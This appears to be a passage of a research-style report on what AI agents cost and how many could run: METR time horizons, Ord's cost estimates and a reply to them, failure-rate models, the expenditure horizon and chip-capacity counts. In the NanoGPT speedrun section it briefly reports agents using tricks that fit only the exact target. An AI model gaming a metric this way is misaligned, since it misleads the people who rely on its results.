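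Such cases may be unusual. For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 business customers and concluded that the reports about Uber and Meta were overstated. They blamed poor incentives at those two companies and didn't find the same incentives elsewhere. But they found that budgets had become normal, which suggests that many companies no longer expect token use to stay reasonable without a limit.

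Flat subscriptions suit chatbots because most people use a fairly predictable number of tokens. Bai and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for agents, since even a simple task can use a large number. GitHub has moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to billing by use, describing the change as an effort to create a "sustainable" business. The customer, rather than the provider, then pays for an agent's long or failed attempts. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants to charge companies only for completed work, according to Roytburg. That would shift the risk back to OpenAI, which would have to predict costs that its models can't yet forecast well.

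### Costs beyond a successful run

Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* found that they cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much, depending on the agent. If an agent succeeds with probability p and tries again until it does, the expected cost is:

**cost per finished task = cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p) ÷ p**

The earlier agent succeeds half the time at $1 per attempt, so each finished task costs $2. If failures cost three times as much as successes, or $3 each, a finished task costs $4.

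Agents also need computers to run their tools. An ordinary virtual machine, a rented share of a server, would add about 3% to the cost of the $6.72 task in the first table, assuming the machine costs 20 cents an hour and the task takes an hour. But the tools can cost far more than the model when an agent tests software on specialised hardware. The $3.3 million rack of GPUs in the earlier example costs $75 an hour when spread over five years, excluding power.

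Several agents working together may read more or fewer tokens than one agent, depending on how much information they share. If four agents split the 200-step task and take 50 steps each, together they read 5.1 million tokens instead of 20.1 million, because their records stay short. But if each also needs 50,000 tokens of background from the others, re-reading it at every step adds 10 million tokens to the total. With more than 75,000 tokens of background each, the team reads more than a single agent would. Extra sessions can save more tokens than they use if they keep the records short. *MemoSync* used additional sessions to manage what the agent remembered, and its users still needed 30% fewer tokens than one comparison group and 19% fewer than the other.

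People also have to check the results. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered said they had handled colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. If an hour of an employee's time costs $100, that is about $690 a month, nearly half of Uber's cap on tokens. This expense doesn't appear on an AI bill, and a company that tracks only the time saved by the agent's own user will miss it too.

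### Do more tokens mean more work?

Agarwal and colleagues compared token use with commits (saved changes to a program's code) for 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. When an engineer made twice as many commits as usual in a week, token use was about 20% higher. When token use doubled, the engineer made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th percentile.

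This doesn't mean most of the tokens were wasted, because commits leave out research, planning and code review. In 89% of survey responses about coding agents, technical staff had used them for something other than coding. In 91%, they said the agent had saved them time that week, with a median of 10 hours. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier randomised trial, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

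JetBrains set no target for token use. Targets can make usage figures even less informative. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard after employees ran throwaway tasks to climb it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company that ordered its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. The number of changes rose 2.09-fold, but AI spending rose at least 20-fold, so the AI cost per change rose almost tenfold. Some of that spending may have gone to useful work that didn't add to the number of changes, but a token bill can't show how much.

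Prices can also distort use. Landymore argues that developers subsidise tokens to attract customers. If so, companies would use fewer tokens at full cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its spending on computing, which gives little support to this argument for its business as a whole. A developer can still lose money on the heaviest users of a flat subscription, and their token counts then include work that they wouldn't have paid for by the token.

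Most of this use still seems to depend on people to start it. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of weekly tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. This is good evidence against large numbers of agents working continuously, but it can't rule out agents that work on their own on weekdays. An agent that answers customers' questions, for example, would use fewer tokens on Sundays if customers asked fewer questions then.

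## Agent tests: what a task costs an agent and a human

Agent tests can show how an agent's cost compares with a person's if the testers also measure how long people take on each task. A company's token bill shows only the agent's cost. One analysis of such tests found that an agent's successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would cost for the same task. But an employer saves much less than 97%, because agents still fail often, and people have to find the failures and redo the work.

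### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a curve to the results:

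**ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)**

Here p is the probability of success, and a and b are constants that differ between agents. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of a ÷ b.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours. The horizon also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work, since Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields. He adds that the error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction.

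*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' 50% horizon doubled every 207 days. Their 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter. Across METR's tasks, how long a task takes a human predicts fairly well how hard it is for agents. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that it predicts poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump in the horizon within that range means something different from a jump elsewhere. The test also has too few long tasks for the newest models. When METR added an early estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

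METR deliberately leaves cost out of its headline figures because it wants to measure the best a model can do. It sets the token limit high enough for the success rate to stop rising. Some models stop improving shortly before they reach the limit, and others long before. When Ord asked METR how much it had spent on each model, METR told him that the totals couldn't show how much spending the performance had required.

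### Ord's hourly costs

Ord found a way around this in December 2025, using a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart gives the 50% horizon that each model reaches if the tester stops every run at a certain cost. He divided one by the other:

**hourly cost = budget per task ÷ 50% horizon reached with that budget**

The hourly cost is per hour of human work. If a model needs a budget of $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10.

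Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve, and he called the point of contact the sweet spot. A 1% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before that point and by less than 1% after it. He also marked a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth, so a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by about 1%.

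| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Lowest rate | $120 |

At $350 an hour, o3's budget for a 1.5-hour task is $525. Half of its attempts at such tasks fail, so if every attempt uses its whole budget, each finished task costs $1,050, compared with $180 for a person.

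Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the cheapest point and at saturation. Ord concluded that agents may reach a given horizon well before companies can afford to use them on tasks of that length. He has the same worry about reasoning models in general.

He called the evidence moderate and listed several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he didn't calculate a trend or plot the costs against release dates. Some curves jump at the end because the model doesn't submit an answer until its budget has almost run out. METR had also estimated the prices of GPT-5 and o3 from the prices of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true costs of running them could be several times lower.

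Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the more basic objection that the curves show what happens when a tester cuts a run short, which isn't the cheapest way to reach a given horizon. An agent set up to work within a small budget could do better than one that METR stopped halfway. Ord accepted this in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts. Epoch AI adds that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so his figures don't include the fall in price that usually follows.

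### The reply to Ord

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. A 2026 analysis on the same blog, also published on LessWrong, tried to do this using METR's records of individual runs. It uses the cost ratio, the inference cost of an agent completing a task divided by the cost of a human doing it.

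For each model, the author took the successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. The median cost ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3%, or about $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a person. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and it didn't rise with task length among successful runs either.

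The author also calculated an "affordable horizon", the longest task an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a budget. That chance is the fitted probability that an agent completes a task of a given length, multiplied by the fitted probability that a successful run costs less than the budget. The affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of human cost.

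A cap of 1/32 is about 3%, so it must rule out many successful runs by a typical frontier model. The cap shortens the horizon but doesn't slow its growth. Some models don't qualify under the tightest caps, so the trend lines don't all cover the same models. The result is still strong evidence that recent progress didn't depend on ever larger spending relative to wages.

Much of the disagreement comes from Ord's dividing the budget in METR's chart by the agent's horizon. That budget applies to every task, long or short. Suppose an agent costs $2 per hour of human work on every task and has a 50% horizon of two hours. Its fitted curve depends partly on its occasional successes on eight-hour tasks, which cost $16 each. If the tester caps spending at $4 per task, those successes become failures and the horizon drops below two hours. The agent therefore needs a budget of $16 per task to reach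 its full horizon. Ord's formula divides that $16 by two hours to get $8 per hour, four times the agent's actual hourly cost.

The gap is larger in METR's data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10. Across models, according to the reply, Ord's method gave 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much could easily create a false trend. The trend also depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR had estimated from o1.

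Ord's figure is far too high as an estimate of the average cost of an hour's work, but it is useful to a buyer who can't tell in advance how long each task is. That buyer has to set one spending cap for all tasks, and the cap is the most that a failed run can cost.

The 3% is also rough, because METR recorded only the total number of tokens in each run. The reply multiplied that total by the plain average of the input and output prices, which is $9 per million tokens for a model that charges $3 for input and $15 for output. With caching, Ramp's customers paid only $0.62 per million for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the true cost ratio could be well under 3% if METR's totals include cached text. The reply compared its estimates with a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded and found them reasonable.

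METR's human times introduce an error in the other direction. The people it hired were new to each project, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long a task takes an expert. If an employee who knew the project could finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes, a cost ratio of 3% would become 12%.

### What failures add to the cost

The reply's weakest point is that its main figures count only successful runs. Agents complete few long tasks, probably the ones that happen to be cheap. The author acknowledges this and offers two checks. Including failed runs raised the median cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. At the 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks, cost ratios also stayed well below 1.

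Both checks use medians, which leave out the effect of a few very expensive runs that a buyer still has to pay for. If an agent succeeds half the time and a failure costs as much as a success, a cost ratio of 3% per run becomes 6% per finished task. At that success rate, if failures cost 5.4 times as much as successes, the worst case in *Beyond Accuracy*, the ratio would be about 19%. Counting failures can multiply the cost of an agent's work several times and still leave it far below a human's wage.

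Retrying works only if the agent can do the task at all. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could keep paying for attempts at the tasks GPT-5 always failed and get nothing.

Most employers would have a person do the tasks an agent can't complete. Suppose a company has 100 two-hour tasks, which would cost $24,000 in wages at $120 an hour. An agent tries all of them at $7.20 each, for a total of $720, and completes half. People do the other 50 for $12,000. The total is $12,720, a saving of 47%. If people also spend 12 minutes checking each result, that adds $2,400 and the saving falls to 37%. If computation were free, the company would save only another $720.

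The company would save more by sending each task straight to the agent or the human, whichever can do it more cheaply. Erol and colleagues' frontier version of the cost-of-pass assumes this. As METR describes it, the measure is the lower of the cheapest model's expected cost of a correct answer and a human expert's cost for each problem. But companies often can't tell beforehand which tasks an agent will fail.

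### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its probability of success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

**probability of success = 2^(−task length ÷ half-life)**

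The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that fails one step rarely recovers. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

If the agent tries again until it succeeds, and every attempt costs the same, the expected cost is:

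**expected cost per success = cost per attempt × 2^(task length ÷ half-life)**

Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours, and each attempt costs $3.60 for every hour the task would take a person, or 3% of a $120 hourly wage. A two-hour task costs $7.20 per attempt and needs two attempts on average, for a total of $14.40. An eight-hour task costs $28.80 per attempt and needs 16 attempts on average, for a total of $461, while a person would charge $960. A 16-hour task needs 256 attempts on average and costs about $14,700, while a person would charge $1,920.

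The agent and the person cost the same when the expected number of attempts is about 33, the inverse of the cost ratio. That happens at a task length of 5.1 half-lives, or 10.1 hours. Halving the cost of an attempt raises the break-even length by only one half-life, or two hours. Doubling the half-life to four hours raises it to 20 hours. To get the same result from cheaper computation alone, the cost per attempt would have to fall 33-fold.

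The time a person spends checking the agent's work matters even more. If a person needs a tenth of the task's normal time to tell whether each attempt succeeded, the break-even point falls from 10.1 hours to 5.9, and free computation would raise it only to 6.6. Agents can therefore take on longer tasks when a program can check the result, as with software that already has good tests.

Splitting work up also lowers the cost in this model. If the eight-hour task consists of four separate two-hour pieces, each piece costs $14.40 to complete and the whole task costs $58 instead of $461. With a person checking every attempt, the split task costs about $250 and the undivided one about $2,000. The saving requires a task that is easy to divide, and each piece must be checkable before the next one starts. METR tries to exclude easily divided tasks from its tests. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics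 problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### When a constant failure rate misleads

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

**probability of success = 2^(−(task length ÷ 50% horizon)^κ)**

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is the half-life model, in which the failure rate is constant. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls with time. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the estimate of κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

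The table applies both versions to the same agent, with a horizon of two hours and a cost of $3.60 per hour of human work.

| Task length | Person's cost | Success, constant rate | Cost per success | Success, κ = 0.6 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $30 | 92% | $0.98 | 82% | $1.10 |
| 2 hours | $240 | 50% | $14.40 | 50% | $14.40 |
| 8 hours | $960 | 6% | $461 | 20% | $142 |
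| 16 hours | $1,920 | 0.4% | $14,700 | 9% | $644 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | 0.0001% | $151 million | 1.5% | $9,400 |

Assuming a constant failure rate understates the risk of failure on short tasks and greatly overstates the cost of long ones. With κ at 0.6, the agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 30 hours, instead of 10. METR's 80% horizons support this change. They are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate implies about 3 times and a κ of 0.6 implies 6.6 times.

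The two versions differ most when a company needs a very reliable agent. The longest task this agent has a 99% chance of completing, its 99% horizon, takes a person 1.7 minutes under a constant rate and about 6 seconds with κ at 0.6. Hamilton found that his curve fits the data about as well as METR's, though METR's gives a much longer 99% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

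A falling curve also doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

The difference affects what retries cost. Suppose half of all two-hour tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts two attempts per success. But the easy tasks need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones 10, so finishing all of them takes 5.6 attempts per task. METR's data are closer to this example than to the formula. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent always succeeded or always failed. Independent runs would have produced about 60%. The table's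 costs for long tasks are therefore too low for a company that needs every task done. A company that gives up after one or two attempts would get the easy tasks done cheaply.

Zhao also found no sign in repeated runs that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For the five best models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that agents become more likely to fail, but that conclusion assumes the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, and it did not hold. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48.

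Zhao then gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result. The error rate fell back to about that of a short task. The test used arithmetic, not agent work, but it supports splitting long jobs at points where someone can check the result.

Results from other tests differ on how success falls as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which the decline was close to what a constant failure rate predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, some models did worse than that. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, compared with the 33% or so that a constant rate implies. The average over all ten models fell less than a constant rate implies, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%. But averaging strong and weak models makes the decline look gentler than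 it is for a typical model, so this average doesn't settle whether the failure rate is constant.

### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons measure only whether an agent succeeds or fails, and they don't specify how much it may spend. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure for work whose results vary in quality. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

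METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

METR interviewed two prolific contestants to estimate the cost of human work. They spent about 140 hours on six contributions that together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every contribution since the contest began, and scaled up its estimates to match the contestants' reports. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

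METR then gave six models one run each. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026 and had 32 H100s for experiments. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chip time over five days. METR reran the agents' solutions many times afterwards, because training times vary and a lucky measurement can look like progress. All the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with a final gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

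A person would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at METR's rate. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required quality.

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

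| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR probably underestimated the cost of human work. Its estimate combined the speed of two of the contest's most successful participants with a junior researcher's salary, and it left out the cost of earlier research that produced some of their ideas. The agents also started from a record that already included some AI-written improvements, which left fewer easy gains. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models in the test, and developers have released stronger ones since.

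Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens for the rest. For this kind of work, cheaper chip time therefore matters more than a more efficient language model. METR thinks its setup wasted money, because the agents had constant access to the chips and ran many unnecessary experiments. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. But METR doubts that a less wasteful setup would have raised the maximum gain, because the agents mostly ran out of good ideas.

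### One good worker or many cheap copies

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times doesn't give ten times the gain. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the ones it can reach, so most of them are gone when a second copy of the same model tries. People start more slowly but can reach more kinds of improvement. In the speedrun, the human effort needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

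The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The maintainer considered such changes less useful for other models than the new designs people often contribute.

Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same tasks, as the unanimous runs in METR's data show, so a hundred cheap copies are a poor substitute for someone who has to solve one hard problem that the model can't. They can replace a worker who does many separate tasks that the model can already do, and they finish sooner by working at the same time.

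A company with such a problem would do best to use the agent first and switch to a person once another dollar spent on the agent brings less than a dollar spent on the person. METR calls the money saved this way the "cost saving", and in its illustration the saving is considerably smaller than the expenditure horizon. Having the agent and the person work together might save more, but METR didn't test that.

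## Capacity estimates: how many agents existing chips could run

The number of agents that could run at the same time depends on the supply of chips as well as on the price of computation. Every estimate of it has the same form:

**number of agents = computation available for inference ÷ computation each agent uses**

Estimates of available computation usually agree to within a factor of two or three. The computation per agent is far less certain, because it depends on what counts as one agent or one worker. For OpenAI in 2025, different definitions give anywhere from about 100,000 to 80 million workers.

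### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that its models could already do. Based on press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. About 480,000 of these served users, and the rest went to training and experiments. Epoch AI concluded that the 480,000 could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or about 12% of their peak 8-bit speed. At its estimate of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5, that is enough for roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

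An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which Epoch AI extrapolated to about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for customers who reach the models through their own software, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. If a person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by about 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks at a rate of 800,000 to 8 million per eight hours of human work, which would make 19 trillion tokens equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

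The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide because the number of machine tokens needed to replace one human token varies with the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought, but it needs many more than a human would to debug code.

### Brains and chip-hours

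An older approach compares chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day averages 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to match about 116,000 brains by that estimate.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million is about 60 times the brain-based figure of 116,000, not around 500 times, as its post says. Even 60 overstates the gap, because the brains in this calculation work around the clock and could each cover three eight-hour shifts. Together they would do the work of about 350,000 people, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

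The methods give different counts because language models generate text with much less computation than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 8.4 tokens a second. GPT-5 could match that rate with 0.8 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain estimate. That estimate is uncertain, and some researchers prefer 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would raise the brain-based count tenfold. It is also a poor guide to present agents, because it assumes software that nobody has.

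A blog post by caseymilkweed, *Compute as People*, instead measures human work in chip-hours. In tests, agents used about $80 of tokens to do work that would take humans 13 hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. That was about half what Amazon charged to rent an H100 for an hour, so the post equates half an H100-hour with an hour of expert work. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million experts working at once. The post estimates that the world has about 1 billion knowledge workers.

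The Amazon price makes this figure too high. H100s rented for about $2 an hour on one-year contracts in late 2024, so $6 would have bought three H100-hours instead of half of one, and the count would fall from 8 million to 1.3 million. But $6 is what a customer pays for the tokens, and the provider spends less than that on chips, which would raise the count.

The table applies each definition to OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents.

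| What counts as one worker | Needed per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thinking | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of work | 4 H100-hours | 2.9 million |
| A brain running around the clock | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 116,000 |

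The METR figures deserve the most weight because they come from work that a model actually did, though they cover only software tasks that GPT-5 could finish.

### Counting from a training run

Before developers' chip stocks were known, forecasters often estimated them from the computing power needed for training. A company with enough chips to train a model can use the same chips to run copies afterwards. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer Holden Karnofsky argued that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The arithmetic works for a very large training run, since 10³⁰ FLOP would run about 300 million copies for a year if each used 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

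Language models have a much lower ratio of training to running costs. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens, and chips equally well used in training and inference,

**tokens the training computation could generate = 6 × N × D ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D**

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate 45 trillion with the computation used to train it. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million a year, so that computation could run only about 140,000 copies for a year. Running 300 million copies would take more than 2,000 times as much training text. Reinforcement learning raises the number of copies somewhat, because it adds training computation without making the model bigger.

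Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and divided that by 115 days, which gives 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token and 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run 300,000 copies. He expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Developers would then need 100 times as many chips for training, while each token would take ten times as much computation to generate. The number of copies those chips could run would therefore grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

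In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated a capacity of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming that the cost per token would stay flat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same year that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The choice between these assumptions matters more as training runs grow. Epoch AI thought a company could spend 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on a 100-day training run by 2030. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the chips used for that run could run 23 million workers. If the cost per token stays flat and the number of tokens grows in line with training computation from ChatGPT's rough level in 2024, they could run about 9 billion.

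Several of these assumptions have aged badly:

- **Model size.** Davidson assumed 500 billion parameters for GPT-4 and ten times as many for GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so Aschenbrenner's flat cost per token was closer, if anything too cautious.
- **Tokens per worker.** Ten tokens a second is 36,000 an hour. GPT-5 needed 3 to 28 times as many for an hour of human work on METR's tasks.
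- **Supply of chips.** Developers now have far more chips than any single model needs for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once.

Critics of the training-run method also argued that a company with a valuable agent would rent more chips. Anthropic has since agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from SpaceX's AI business for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

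### The estimate with newer chip figures

Epoch AI now estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates capacity from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives 1.64 million. OpenAI's capacity was roughly quadrupling each year, so a few months of growth can explain most of the increase from the earlier figure of 1.1 million.

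OpenAI split its computation about evenly between inference and research in 2025, which leaves roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference. That is 1.8 times the earlier figure. If everything else in Epoch AI's calculation stays the same, the results rise in proportion:

| | Original estimate | Reworked for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity (H100-equivalents) | 480,000 | 870,000 |
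| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Workers, by human thinking | 80 million | about 140 million |
| Workers, by METR tasks | 2.4–24 million | 4.3–43 million |
| Workers, combined median | 7 million | 13 million |
| Brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 116,000 | 210,000 |

The better chip count hardly reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the number of tokens per worker. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold again during the year. If half of that capacity went to inference, the combined median would be about 50 million workers by the end of 2026.

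Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running by then if chips are installed and running one quarter after sale, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters. Running a model like GPT-5 on all 16 million would give about 230 million workers at the median exchange rate.

More recently, Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes a surge in 2023. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The slower rate looks like the better guide to 2026, and at that pace total sales would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of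 the year.

### Growth without double counting

Better chips, more spending and more efficient models all raise the number of agents that can run, but it's easy to count better chips twice. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, so growth in their number already includes improvements in the chips. In 2025 the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70%. If performance per dollar also rose by 49%, in line with the trend for average purchases, the capacity of newly bought chips would grow about 2.5-fold. Multiplying growth in H100-equivalents by another 1.49 would count the hardware improvement again.

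The efficiency of models is a separate factor. The table uses the rough threefold yearly gain that price records suggest, and starts from 10 million workers:

| What grows | Growth per year | Workers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock only | 2.6 times | 68 million |
| Chip stock and model efficiency | 7.8 times | 610 million |
| The same, with hardware gains counted twice | 11.6 times | 1.35 billion |

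The middle row applies only to workers of fixed ability. If a company always runs the best model, the number of workers it can run could grow more slowly than the chip stock if newer models use more tokens per task.

The 2.6 in the table is the latest yearly growth factor for 8-bit capacity. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew faster, by 4.6 times. Multiplying 4.6 by 3 would probably count some gains twice, because the 3, which comes from falling prices, may already include savings from faster memory.

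*Compute as People* projects that existing chips could do the work of 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, because the cost of inference falls at least tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from newer hardware, which doesn't increase what chips already in use can do. But the projection also leaves out growth in the number of chips. The two errors nearly cancel, since correcting both gives a yearly increase in capacity of 7.8 times instead of 10.

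### How many agents fit on a chip

An agent's record takes up memory for as long as the agent is active, so estimates of how many agents a chip can run may be badly wrong if they count FLOP alone. According to NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, and required either 20 or 60 tokens a second for each agent. Mujtaba reports that each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once in the benchmark, while each H200 supported only 1.4.

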